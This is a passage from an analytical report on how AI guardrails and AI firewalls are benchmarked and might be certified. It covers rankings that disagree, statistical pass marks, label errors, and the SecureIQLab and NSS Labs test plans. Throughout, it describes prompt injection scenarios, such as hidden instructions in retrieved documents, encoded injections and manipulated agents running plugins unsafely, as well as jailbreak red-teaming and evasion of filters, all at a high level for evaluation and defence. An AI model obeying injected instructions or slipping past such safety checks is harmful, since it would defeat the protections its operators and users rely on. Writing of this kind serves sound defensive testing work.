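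How a developer defines harm can determine a guardrail's result for a whole category. Nvidia's taxonomy includes profanity, but Meta's does not. In that comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard caught 85% of the profane texts and Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 12%. Llama Guard's low score in this category largely reflects Meta's taxonomy, although Harsh and colleagues call models like it dangerously conservative.

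Even the threshold for the labels can reverse a ranking. Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with different cut-offs for the toxicity score, leaving the guardrails unchanged. These are the F1 scores of the five models with the highest recall:

| Model | Unsafe above 0.3 | Unsafe above 0.5 | Unsafe above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 0.819 | 0.756 | 0.494 |
| Nemotron Safety | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.525 |
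| WildGuard | 0.739 | 0.734 | 0.531 |
| MD-Judge | 0.715 | 0.720 | 0.543 |
| Granite Guardian | 0.692 | 0.726 | 0.553 |

Ranked by F1, Qwen Guard is first and Granite Guardian last at the lowest cut-off, and the order is exactly reversed at the highest. Fewer items count as unsafe at a higher cut-off, so a guardrail that flags a lot of text produces more false positives. Harsh and colleagues describe the rankings as stable, which is true of recall but not of F1.

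A filter that blocked everything would rank first on recall, their preferred measure. It would also have an F1 of about 0.71 on their main test, better than eight of the 14 models.

F1 can also make a useless filter look better than a cautious one. Young and Poly-Guard both report that the 1B version of Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version, and conclude that larger models aren't always safer. But half the items in Poly-Guard are unsafe, and in every domain about half of what the 1B model flagged was unsafe too, so it did no better than flagging at random. The 8B model scored lower because it flagged much less, though its verdicts were more informative in several domains.

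Benchmarks also differ in how they average scores. Artificial Analysis gives its three datasets equal weight so that ToxicChat doesn't dominate, so a prompt in XSTest counts roughly 11 times as much as one in ToxicChat. GuardBench's public leaderboard averages six F1 scores, four of them for translations of the same English prompts. MD-Judge would have ranked fifth on the two English scores alone, but it ranked eleventh overall because it did poorly on the translations. An organization that serves only English speakers would be better off with the English ranking.

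IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places on that leaderboard when it opened. The result is credible, since the European Commission's researchers had no stake in it. But the third-place model, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, came seventh of ten in Young's study.

Some disagreements are too large for any of these explanations to account for. MD-Judge was among the best models in the original GuardBench paper, with an F1 of 0.86 on English prompts. In Poly-Guard, the first version of MD-Judge scored below 0.1 in almost every domain. The set-ups probably differed, since the model's makers trained it partly on question-and-answer pairs, but neither paper explains the gap. A certification scheme would have to let suppliers check how the laboratory had run their products.

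### Other languages and agents

Most of these tests are in English. For GuardBench, Bassani and Sanchez used software to translate about 31,000 prompts into German, French, Italian and Spanish. Native speakers gave about 100 translations in each language an average rating of more than four out of five. MD-Judge's F1 fell from 0.86 in English to 0.68 in German and 0.66 in Italian. Llama Guard Defensive, a version that Nvidia's researchers had trained further, fell only from 0.85 to 0.82 in both. Neither model had received safety training in those languages. A product's English score is therefore a poor basis for promising how it will perform in Italian, which is why the shop's contract listed its languages.

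Translated prompts are convenient for testing but limited, because they contain the harms and phrases that English speakers thought of and no local slang. Scores also vary a lot between multilingual benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) reports that the model has an F1 of 0.97 on harmful prompts in one multilingual test, Aya Redteaming, and 0.72 in another, XSafety. These are the supplier's own figures, and they are averaged over languages, so a strong result in Spanish could hide a weak one in Thai.

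Monitors of agents are even harder to compare, because none of the comparisons above tests a guardrail on an agent's tool calls. Waibl and colleagues list this gap among the limits of their work, and Artificial Analysis wants future benchmarks to cover it. Labelled records such as ATBench and R-Judge exist, but researchers have mostly used them to test their own methods against a few others, and nobody has used them to compare the commercial monitors. The shop could therefore find several rankings for its input filter but none for the component that checks its refunds.

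### How close they come to a conformance suite

A conformance suite needs written requirements, items that suppliers haven't seen, fixed versions and an owner with no product to sell. Here is how the candidates compare on three of these:

| Benchmark | Written requirements | Unseen items | Independent owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardBench | No, each dataset has its own definition | Few | Yes |
| Poly-Guard | Yes, over 1,000 rules | No, the items are public | Partly, because of Virtue AI |
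| BELLS-O | 11 described categories | Restricted, but available on request | Yes |
| Harsh and colleagues | Eight named categories | No | An AI company |
| Artificial Analysis | Only for models that take a policy | No | Yes, but working with Nvidia |
| Young | No | The 145 new prompts, apart from published examples | Yes |

Poly-Guard comes closest to providing the requirements a conformance test needs, because a supplier whose guardrail fails an item can look up the rule and dispute the verdict. However, many of its rules come from codes of conduct for employees and laws for companies, which don't always translate into a decision about a single chat message. No benchmark in the table sets a maximum miss rate or false alarm rate, so a supplier can't use any of them to determine whether its guardrail has passed.

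Versioning is weak almost everywhere. GuardBench's software downloads each dataset from its original source, so a change at the source could alter the test. Mozilla.ai's table lists every dataset's version as "unspecified". BELLS-O's conclusion about cost changed between two versions. Such corrections are good for research, but a certificate would have to name the version of the benchmark as well as the product.

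Independent benchmarks are easier to find than they used to be. Waibl and colleagues point out that a guardrail supplier publishes the AI Guardrails Index and that its own products lead most categories. Another supplier, White Circle, owns *CircleGuardBench*, which combines accuracy, speed and resistance to attack in a single score. GuardBench and BELLS-O have no such conflict of interest. Anyone can run GuardBench's software, though suppliers who want their results listed have to contact Bassani's team.

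Keeping test items secret is the hardest requirement to meet because it conflicts with repeatability, which NIST also asks for. Suppliers can train on published items, but if the items are secret, nobody except the owner can repeat the test or find mistakes in the labels. Young's refund request shows how much a debatable label can matter. One compromise would be to publish the rules and a large practice set, keep a second set of the same kind secret for certification, and release that set once a new one has replaced it. Suppliers could then challenge old labels without knowing the next test. The owner would have to pay for new items each time and show that each set was as difficult as the last.

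## Turning a test score into a pass mark

The shop's contract allows its filter to miss at most 5% of unsafe messages and to block at most 1% of safe ones. Passing every filter that scores within these limits on a test would let through some that exceed them, because a test is only a sample. The risk is greater when the sample is small. For example, a filter that misses 10% of unsafe messages has a 12% chance of catching all of the first 20. The pass mark has to be strict enough that a filter over the limit would rarely reach it.

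### A test without misses

Suppose a filter misses a share p of unsafe messages, and a laboratory tests it on n of them, each picked independently and at random. The chance that the filter catches them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of p at which that chance would be only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

A laboratory therefore needs 59 items without a miss to show a miss rate under 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. These numbers rise with the level of confidence the laboratory wants. For a limit of 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing automated control policies, needs about 45 clean tests at 90% confidence and would need 90 at 99%.

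Medicine has used this "rule of three" since at least the 1970s. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use it to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had.

None of the eight public test suites that Kaur (2026) examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is large enough to show that an AI model gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time. The largest has 2,100 items. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 59% chance of getting through all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a popular suite, without a failure. To show a rate below one in 100,000, an evaluator would need almost 300,000 answers without a failure. For limits this low, Kaur argues that evaluators should admit that a benchmark can't settle the matter and look for other evidence.

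### Allowing some misses

A rule of no misses fails many good filters. One with a true miss rate of 2%, well within the shop's limit, has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 items without a miss. A longer test can allow some misses and still be just as hard on filters that exceed the limit. In every row of this table, a filter exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing:

| Misses allowed | Items for a 5% limit | Chance that a filter missing 2% passes | Items for a 1% limit |
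|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 473 |
| 5 | 208 | 76% | 1,049 |
| 10 | 336 | 92% | 1,693 |

The score has to be well below the limit, since even 10 misses in 336 is only 3%. The number of items needed grows quickly as the score approaches the limit. A filter that missed 4% of the test items would need about 1,350 items to show that its miss rate was under 5%. A supplier that wants to promise a miss rate under 5% should therefore build a filter that misses about 2%.

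Measuring the false alarm rate requires a separate set of safe messages. If the shop allowed five errors in each set, it would need 208 unsafe messages and 1,049 safe ones. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, too few to establish a false alarm rate under 1% even if the filter blocks none of them.

### A limit for each harm category

An overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. If a tenth of the unsafe test items concern self-harm, a filter could miss half of those, catch everything else and still have an overall miss rate of 5%. A buyer who worries about this would want a limit for each harm category, and each category would then need its own full set of test items. For Llama Guard 3's 14 categories and a limit of 1%, that is 14 × 299, or 4,186 items. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guardrail whose developers divided harmful requests into 2,416 subcategories. Certifying each at 1% would take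 more than 720,000 items.

Allowing no misses is far too strict with this many items. A filter that missed only 0.1% in every category, a tenth of the permitted rate, would have a 1.5% chance of catching all 4,186. Allowing five misses in each category would raise its chance of passing to 99%, but the test would need 14,686 items.

The wording of the certificate affects whether the laboratory needs a further correction. If a filter has to pass in every category, no correction is needed, because one bad category is enough to make a pass unlikely. If the certificate instead lists whichever categories the filter passed, each extra category adds another chance of a lucky pass. A filter exactly at the limit in all 14 categories would have about a 51% chance of passing at least one. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which addresses the same problem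 in software that reads amounts and account numbers, suggests dividing the 5% allowance for error among the requirements. With 14 categories, each would then need 561 clean items instead of 299.

### Test items that resemble one another

The calculations so far assume independent items, but developers often write many prompts from a few templates. A filter that misses one version will probably miss others like it. Kaur uses a standard correction for this:

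effective number of items = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 299 prompts provides about as much information as 88 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur calls this an approximation and recommends a statistical model that includes the families directly.

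Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent items either. Anthropic reported four failures among 328 prompts for Claude 2, but it had sampled five replies to each prompt. Kaur points out that a reader can estimate the share of prompts that caused trouble but not the share of harmful replies, which is what matters to users. A laboratory testing a guardrail whose verdicts vary between runs should therefore publish both the number of prompts with at least one failure and the total number of failures across all runs.

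### Precision when harm is rare

Precision, unlike the two error rates, depends on s, the share of traffic that is harmful:

precision = recall × s ÷ (recall × s + false alarm rate × (1 − s))

Here is a filter with 95% recall and a false alarm rate of 1%, on 100,000 requests:

| Harmful share | Harmful requests blocked | Safe requests blocked | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 500 | 99% | 0.97 |
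| 7% | 6,650 | 930 | 88% | 0.91 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 999 | 9% | 0.16 |

The middle row is close to the mix in the ToxicChat dataset. At a company where one request in 1,000 is harmful, about ten of every eleven blocked customers would have done nothing wrong.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured this effect with a detector from another field. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two collections in which most or all items were genuine cases. On a third, where only 10.5% were genuine, its precision was 18.3%, compared with the 17.7% the formula had predicted.

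*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, uses the formula in reverse to calculate how good a tool would have to be. If 1% of cases are genuine, the tool's recall must be at least 99 times its false alarm rate for at least half the alarms to be right. The filter in the table has a ratio of 95, so it falls just short. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the ratio must be at least 999. A filter with 95% recall would then need a false alarm rate below 0.1%, and showing that would take about 3,150 safe items without a false alarm.

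This filter would meet a requirement of "F1 of at least 0.9" on the 7% mix and fail it on the 0.1% mix. A certificate should therefore give the operating point, with an upper bound on each of its two error rates. Integrators can then work out the precision for their own traffic. The certificate could also state how much change would invalidate it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a guardrail as damaged if an update to the underlying model changes its false alarm rate by a factor of two or more in either direction while the threshold stays the same.

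### Errors in the labels

If the pass mark allows no misses, wrong labels can make passing almost impossible. For example, if 2% of the items marked unsafe are really safe, a perfect filter tested on 299 items marked unsafe has about a 0.2% chance of finishing without an apparent miss.

Disagreement about labels is much more common than that. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had AI models label replies from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, and found conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the samples. *Protect* (2025), a paper on a guardrail for companies, used a stronger model to check its training labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly on items wrongly marked as violations. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of their guardrail's apparent errors and blamed the benchmark's label for 731, though they may have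 been generous because they were judging their own product.

A certifier with a 1% limit would need labels many times better than these figures indicate, although none of them is the error rate of a carefully reviewed test set. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers a different language task, cites evidence that label errors can change how models rank once the models are about as accurate as the labels.

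Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes of disagreement among labellers. Some labellers misunderstand the task, which training can fix. Some policies are vague, for example about whether a lesson may quote offensive language, and clearer wording can fix that. Some labellers have different values, and a majority vote hides that disagreement without resolving it. The owner of a conformance suite would have to decide whose judgement the labels represent and publish the decision.

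Having people re-examine only the items that a filter missed is a quick remedy, since there should be few of them, but it can only help the supplier. Reviewers will never find the safe items that were labelled "unsafe" and wrongly blocked, which still count as catches. It would be fairer to check all the labels before the test, or to review a random sample of catches as well.

### Second attempts and secret items

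A supplier whose filter fails will probably change it and try again. If the laboratory reuses the test items, the supplier can correct the filter for just the items it missed, and the new score will be poor evidence of how the filter handles other messages.

Even a result of only "pass" or "fail" gives the supplier some help. Suppose it submits ten versions of a filter, all exactly at the limit, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 40%, compared with 5% for a single version. Real versions of one filter share most of their errors, so the advantage would be smaller, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of it for guardrails. A laboratory could compensate by dividing its 5% allowance for false passes among ten attempts in advance. For a limit of 1%, each attempt would then need 528 items without an error instead of 299.

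A related problem arises if the laboratory checks the results partway through to decide whether to continue. *CORE-RL* recommends enlarging a test only while a pass still looks possible, which saves money but also gives a component more chances to pass by luck. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method for testing ordinary software with bounds that remain valid no matter when the tester stops, though it requires modestly more tests. Such bounds work only if each added item is new, so they don't protect against a supplier that has already seen the items.

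Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain hidden test sets under controlled access. The evidence that guardrails need hidden test sets is indirect. The best-known example is the gap in performance that Young found between public and new prompts, which debatable labels may partly explain. Researchers who study word meanings have also begun to build new test sets because AI models may have seen the old ones.

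A laboratory that replaces a hidden test set has to show that the new one is equally difficult, which is much harder than showing that one filter is under a limit. It could run an unchanged filter on both sets, but they would need to be large. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 items per group for a good chance of distinguishing a 1% rate from a 0.5% rate.

### Random samples and determined attackers

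A bound from a random sample applies only to messages like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of text similarity. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 or 0.19, but their similarity to the real queries was about 0.06. Most of those users were not attacking anything, so this doesn't show that the benchmarks differ from real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

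A filter that passes the test may still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose a filter misses one unsafe message in 10,000. It has a 74% chance of passing a test that allows no misses in 2,995 items. But someone who tried 10,000 different unsafe messages would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and could then reuse and share it. An attacker who learned from each refusal would probably need far fewer attempts.

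Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, express the difference as a minimum expected loss. If an attacker is responsible for a share α of all uses and succeeds with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, the expected loss per use is at least

α × σ × λ

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 at the shop is an attack, half the attacks succeed, and each success costs $2,000. The loss is then at least 10 cents per conversation, or $100,000 per million conversations. The filter's average miss rate doesn't appear in the formula, and a random test can't measure σ.

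### Vassilev's theorem

Some researchers have tried to prove that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every attack. In the best-known attempt, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, 2026), NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev extends Kurt Gödel's result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

The theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it receives a proof that it can verify. For any policy that forbids certain prompts, and for any checker, Vassilev argues that there is a true statement related to the forbidden prompts that the checker will never accept, whatever proof it receives. The argument, which follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, has four steps:

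1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer and it remains forbidden.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. For infinitely many forbidden prompts x, it is therefore true that "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".
3. Suppose the checker could verify this statement for some x. Then one could write a program that tries all prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that x.
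4. The program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed amount of code. For large n it is much shorter than n bits, yet it outputs x. This contradicts the statement that the checker has just verified.

The first version assumes unlimited prompt length and computing power. A second version covers real systems with a maximum prompt length. It assumes that the policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts, and that the system has access to every program that outputs a prompt within the limit.

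Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The statement the checker can't verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. Suppose a policy forbids every prompt that contains the word "casino". The theorem applies to this policy, so there are true statements about the forbidden prompts that no checker can verify, but a filter can still enforce the policy perfectly by searching for the word.

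Amer and colleagues state the limit more precisely. They call a policy decidable if some program can always determine, in finite time, whether a text violates it. If a language model can produce every possible text, a perfect guardrail exists exactly when the policy is decidable. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a policy that forbids programs from ever performing a harmful action, judged from their code alone, is not. For such a policy, every guardrail makes infinitely many mistakes, and one that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

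Even this result has limits. If texts have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect guardrail exists in principle, though it may be impractical to build. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate. A monitor that observes every action and can stop it can enforce a ban on specified actions exactly, which is consistent with the results for the shop's refund rules.

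Pérez-Acle (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* about a gatekeeper that reads programs before they run. Consider a program that searches for the solution to a puzzle and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Running the program can reveal a violation, but it can never prove that none will occur, and no checkable set of rules can certify every safe program of this kind. Pérez-Acle also ran simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs built to defeat the gatekeeper. The difficult cases came from the programs built to defeat it and were not typical of random programs, so a test on random programs would give little warning of them.

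Poly-Guard's attacks on leading guardrails showed that the practical warning in Vassilev's paper is sound, even though the paper's theorem doesn't establish it. Vassilev acknowledges that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, and that defenders can make the search harder. NIST's announcement of the paper recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating defenses frequently and preparing to recover quickly. The goal is to make a new attack require more resources than attackers have.

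### Certificates that allow for attackers

One response is to let certificates expire. Gray and colleagues describe a scheme in which a product with no errors gets a two-year certificate, while one with some errors gets a one-year certificate and its supplier must correct them before renewal. Both periods look long for a guardrail, because a new attack can make a test result obsolete overnight. A certificate should therefore also lapse if somebody demonstrates a working attack and the supplier doesn't fix the weakness within an agreed time.

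Another response is to keep testing after certification, using new items every month to check whether the filter can handle recent attacks. The shop might prefer to measure the miss rate on its own traffic, but this would take a lot of reviewing because unsafe messages are rare. If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers would have to read about 299,000 messages to find 299 unsafe ones.

An AI model could do the reading, but its misses would distort the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with transaction agents. In one set of conversations it reported none, and no statistical correction could recover the true rate from that zero. The shop would need people to check a random sample of the messages the judge cleared.

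The third reply is to report how much effort an attack takes instead of how often the filter fails. A laboratory could hire several teams, give each the same time and number of attempts, and publish how many got through and how long the first success took. Each team's whole campaign counts as one trial. Kaur warns that even a hundred attempts by one expert, each based on the last, are a single trial. If ten independent teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success is still 26%, and that bound applies only to teams of similar skill and resources.

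The teams also have to be good enough that their failure to break a filter is evidence that the filter is strong. Suppose a team breaks 90% of weak filters and 10% of strong ones. If it fails against a new filter, the odds that the filter is weak fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team breaks 90% of weak filters and 85% of strong ones, a failure cuts the odds only to two-thirds of what they were. Kaur therefore recommends first trying the procedure on a target with a known weakness, which few developers report having done.

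The effort needed to get past a safety component is closer to what an integrator needs to know about attackers than a miss rate is, but it can drop suddenly. Once somebody publishes an attack that took a skilled team 200 hours to find, the next person can use it with almost no effort.

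## How independent laboratories test AI firewalls

In spring 2026, two commercial laboratories in Austin, Texas, announced tests of AI firewalls. SecureIQLab published a full test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), in March, and NSS Labs published its own methodology in April. Both companies already test network firewalls, and they have brought the practices and conflicts of interest of that business to AI firewall testing.

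### SecureIQLab's plan, step by step

SecureIQLab begins by choosing products from market leaders, challengers that analysts or security staff recommend, and newcomers with a different approach. It considered 18 products, including Cloudflare's Firewall for AI, Check Point's Lakera, Google's Model Armor and Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. The list includes nothing from Amazon or Microsoft, and none of the open-weight guardrail models that dominate the public benchmarks. If a supplier doesn't volunteer its product, SecureIQLab can buy it.

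Some products are out of scope, such as tools that look for security gaps but block nothing. The most important exclusion is firewalls made only for agents or for MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools. One scenario tests whether a product stops a manipulated model from running a plugin unsafely, but the shop in the earlier examples would learn little about the component that checks its refunds. Investors are funding agent firewalls. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes one that inspects agents' plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and excessive permissions.

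SecureIQLab builds applications around a language model and fills them with synthetic data, including canary values, which are fake secrets that are easy to recognise if they leak. It tests each firewall in a separate copy of this environment, using the supplier's recommended default settings with no custom tuning, because many customers install products that way. SecureIQLab also switches on every generally available protection that the test covers. A customer who leaves some of them off or changes a threshold is using a configuration that the laboratory didn't test.

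The laboratory next runs a smoke test, a short check that the firewall intercepts the traffic, stops a simple prompt injection, writes logs and stays up under normal load. Without this test, the laboratory could mistake a setup error for a weakness in the firewall.

The main test has 24 protection scenarios. Eight concern what users send, 13 concern what the model produces, and three concern the documents that an application looks up to answer a question. In one of these three, a document contains hidden instructions for the model. Another eight scenarios test for false alarms, and many of them mirror an attack:

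| Attack | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Training material that discusses prompt injection |
| Injection disguised by language or encoding | Ordinary message in several scripts |
| Payment card number | 16-digit number that isn't a card |
| Oversized prompt that wastes computing power | Long contract to summarise |
| Malicious system command in a reply | Request to explain a system command |

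These pairs are a good test of whether a firewall recognises an attack or only its vocabulary. But the false alarm rate on such difficult cases will probably be higher than on a shop's ordinary messages, so the shop couldn't use it to predict how many customers the firewall would block.

Two of the output scenarios may measure the application rather than the firewall. They check whether the application makes the model's web code harmless before displaying it and puts the model's database queries into a safe form before running them. SecureIQLab supplies the application, so the laboratory could be responsible for a failure.

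Automated scripts run the attacks in bulk, and people add more inventive ones by hand. SecureIQLab runs each test case several times, which shows whether a firewall's verdicts are consistent but doesn't add independent test items. The plan doesn't state how many different prompts each scenario contains and refers readers to the company for details. Without that number, readers can't calculate an upper bound on a product's miss rate.

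Suppliers then receive their own preliminary results and have two weeks to dispute them with evidence. SecureIQLab retests a product only if it accepts that the configuration was wrong. It applies any change in scoring to all products and has the final say. Suppliers can use this procedure to correct an undeserved failure. It will rarely uncover an undeserved pass, because the only supplier that sees the result has no reason to dispute it. Finally, SecureIQLab writes a report on each product and a comparison of them all. If the testers find an unknown vulnerability, they tell the supplier privately and allow time for a fix before making the vulnerability public.

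The plan is imprecise in places where a certification scheme would have to be exact. The scenarios follow a list of ten risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and SecureIQLab states that it uses the 2025 edition. But its table lists a flood of requests under LLM04, "Model Denial of Service", a code from an older edition. In the 2025 list, LLM04 is data poisoning.

### What a score of 75% means

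SecureIQLab grades each attack by whether the firewall blocked it and whether it logged it:

| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Blocked and logged | 100% |
| Blocked, not logged | 75% |
| Logged, not blocked | 25% |
| Neither | 0% |

Credit for logging is reasonable. Security staff who never hear of blocked attacks can't tell that somebody is probing their product, and a log of a successful attack at least lets them respond. The trouble starts when the laboratory adds the grades up. If every attack has equal weight, these three firewalls get the same total:

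| Firewall | Blocked and logged | Blocked only | Logged only | Neither | Miss rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | All | 0 | 0 | 0% | 75% |
| B | Two-thirds | 0 | One-third | 0 | 33% | 75% |
| C | Three-quarters | 0 | 0 | One-quarter | 25% | 75% |

Firewall A stops everything and needs better logs, which the integrator might be able to add. Firewall B lets every third attack through. For a score S of 75% or more, the miss rate can be anything from zero up to

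(1 − S) ÷ 0.75

A firewall that scores 96% could therefore have missed no attacks or as many as 5.3% of them, slightly more than the shop's contract allows. A firewall that scores below 75% must have missed at least 1 − S ÷ 0.75 of the attacks, so one that scores 36% must have missed at least 52%. The real totals will be even harder to interpret, because SecureIQLab weights attacks by their risk and relevance to businesses, and the plan doesn't list the weights.

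The scoring table also has no row for a legitimate message that the firewall blocks. A firewall that blocked and logged everything would get full marks on the attacks. It would fail the eight false-alarm scenarios, but SecureIQLab doesn't specify how much they count towards the score. SecureIQLab grades ease of installation, policy management and four other practical matters on the same four-step scale, but reports them as a separate score, so an easy installation can't make up for missed attacks.

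Buyers could avoid most of these problems if the published reports counted the four outcomes and false alarms separately. The plan has no overall pass mark, so the test would rank AI firewalls without certifying that any is good enough.

### The antivirus industry's rules for testers

SecureIQLab designed its test to comply with a standard from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a non-profit whose members include testers and suppliers of security software. AMTSO adopted its first principles in 2008. According to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*, the principles and a companion guide to testing came out of discussions among more than 40 security experts, testers and journalists. One of the basic rules required testers to check whether their malware samples were really malicious.

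General principles did not end disputes over testing. Jacob (2017), in *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*, reported that "several recent controversies in published tests" had shown the need for something more objective. Laboratories began using the resulting standard in 2018, and its rules suggest what had gone wrong, or what people feared would. AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) treats it as unfair to show the samples to some suppliers in advance, or to test a product with features switched off when the plan didn't provide for it. Participating suppliers must disclose any feature that reacts to file names or folders known to belong to testers. They must also disclose any "golden sample" they have submitted, meaning a version made to do well in tests and never given to ordinary customers.

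To comply, a laboratory must announce its plan at least five business days before the test starts, including the method, the scoring and the origin of the samples. The final report must disclose who paid, any conflicts of interest and whether a supplier had already seen the samples. Suppliers can choose "participant" status, which entitles them to check how the tester configured their product and to publish comments on the results. AMTSO's *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2024 (series)* records a test in which only 5 of 24 suppliers chose this status, and AMTSO still confirmed that the test complied.

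All of this concerns how the test is conducted and disclosed. AMTSO states that the standard doesn't assure accurate results and that confirmation is not an endorsement of any product, or even of the test. Confirmation also differs from accreditation, in which an outside body assesses a laboratory's competence. AMTSO's *Reader beware when test results are used in marketing* concedes that a test designed to produce a predetermined result could comply fully. AMTSO argues that the manipulation would be plain to anyone who read the documents, but that is true only if the documents are detailed enough and someone who understands them reads them. For SecureIQLab's test, a reader would need at least the weights and the number of prompts.

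AMTSO's *Fundamental Principles of Testing* (2019) forbids antivirus testers to create new malware because it might escape and harm the public, so they work with samples that criminals have already released. AI firewall testers, however, write many of their own attacks, and CIO Influence describes a SecureIQLab platform on which AI agents generate and adapt them. A new jailbreak is less dangerous to keep in a laboratory than a new virus, though it could still leak. The bigger problem is that an invented attack may not resemble anything real attackers do. AMTSO runs a shared repository to which its members and others submit malware samples daily. A similar collection of prompts from real attacks would help every laboratory that tests guardrails.

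### NSS Labs' methodology

NSS Labs tests what it calls AI Protection Systems, products that work outside the model, application or agent they protect. On April 28, 2026, NSS Labs (2026) announced eight areas of testing:

- resistance to prompt injection;
- prevention of data theft;
- resilience of the system;
- accuracy of policy enforcement;
- security of agents and their tool calls;
- logging and auditability;
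- speed and capacity;
- integration with different models.

NSS Labs mainly adds tests of tool calls, which SecureIQLab barely covers. It also runs hundreds of thousands of variations of its attacks, but the number of distinct patterns behind them would be a better measure of the strength of the evidence.

NSS Labs withholds some test cases from suppliers so that they can't prepare for them. It tests each product only on the features that its supplier documents publicly, because no product does everything and customers will combine several. This makes sense for those customers, but it moves the test away from a common specification. Two firewalls could both do well on different tests, so an integrator couldn't assume that one can replace the other. A supplier could also avoid a difficult test by not documenting the feature. NSS Labs in effect treats each supplier's documentation as the contract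 that its product must meet, and the integrator still has to compare the contracts.

| | SecureIQLab | NSS Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | One scenario on unsafe plugins; agent firewalls excluded | One of eight areas |
| Amount of testing | 24 attack and 8 false-alarm scenarios | Hundreds of thousands of attack variations |
| What each product faces | The same scenarios, except in optional areas | Tests of its documented features |
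| Outside partners | None; the laboratory funds the test | Keysight Technologies as lead partner |

NSS Labs worked closely with industry on its testing. In March it named Keysight, which builds test environments, as lead partner (NSS Labs, 2026). In the same month it published a white paper on guardrail testing with support from F5, Amazon's AWS and Microsoft (Knowles, 2026, *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears*). A Microsoft security architect called the paper's guidance "vendor-agnostic". All three companies sell guardrails, and Agent Security Index lists a product from each. NSS Labs also invited suppliers and businesses that use AI to comment on the draft methodology (NSS Labs, 2026).

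Suppliers know their products' weaknesses better than anyone, so a laboratory that ignored them would probably write a worse test. AMTSO's standard also came from a group of suppliers and testers that once included NSS Labs. But suppliers benefit from tests that reward what their products already do. NSS Labs could let readers judge the suppliers' influence by publishing each supplier's comments and the changes that followed.

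### No results yet

SecureIQLab planned to begin testing on May 18 and publish on July 20, 2026. By early December neither laboratory appeared to have published results for any AI firewall. The public record of the test, AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), lists the July date as the publication date, but that doesn't show that a report came out. A delay wouldn't be unusual. SecureIQLab announced an earlier test in June 2023, and AMTSO's record of it, *SecureIQLab XDR CyberRisk Validation Q3 2023* (2025), gives a publication date in May 2025. If a report on hosted AI firewalls took that long, most of the products in it would have changed.

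SecureIQLab has tested cloud firewalls, which protect networks rather than models. In March 2026 it published security scores for 12 products, ranging from 36.3% to 98.5% (SecureIQLab, 2026). Its *ACFW v2.0 CyberRisk Validation Comparative Report* states that each product faced about 4,500 attacks and that the average score against advanced evasion methods was only 48.7%. If AI firewalls differ as much, a buyer who relied on suppliers' claims could end up with a very poor product.

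### Who pays

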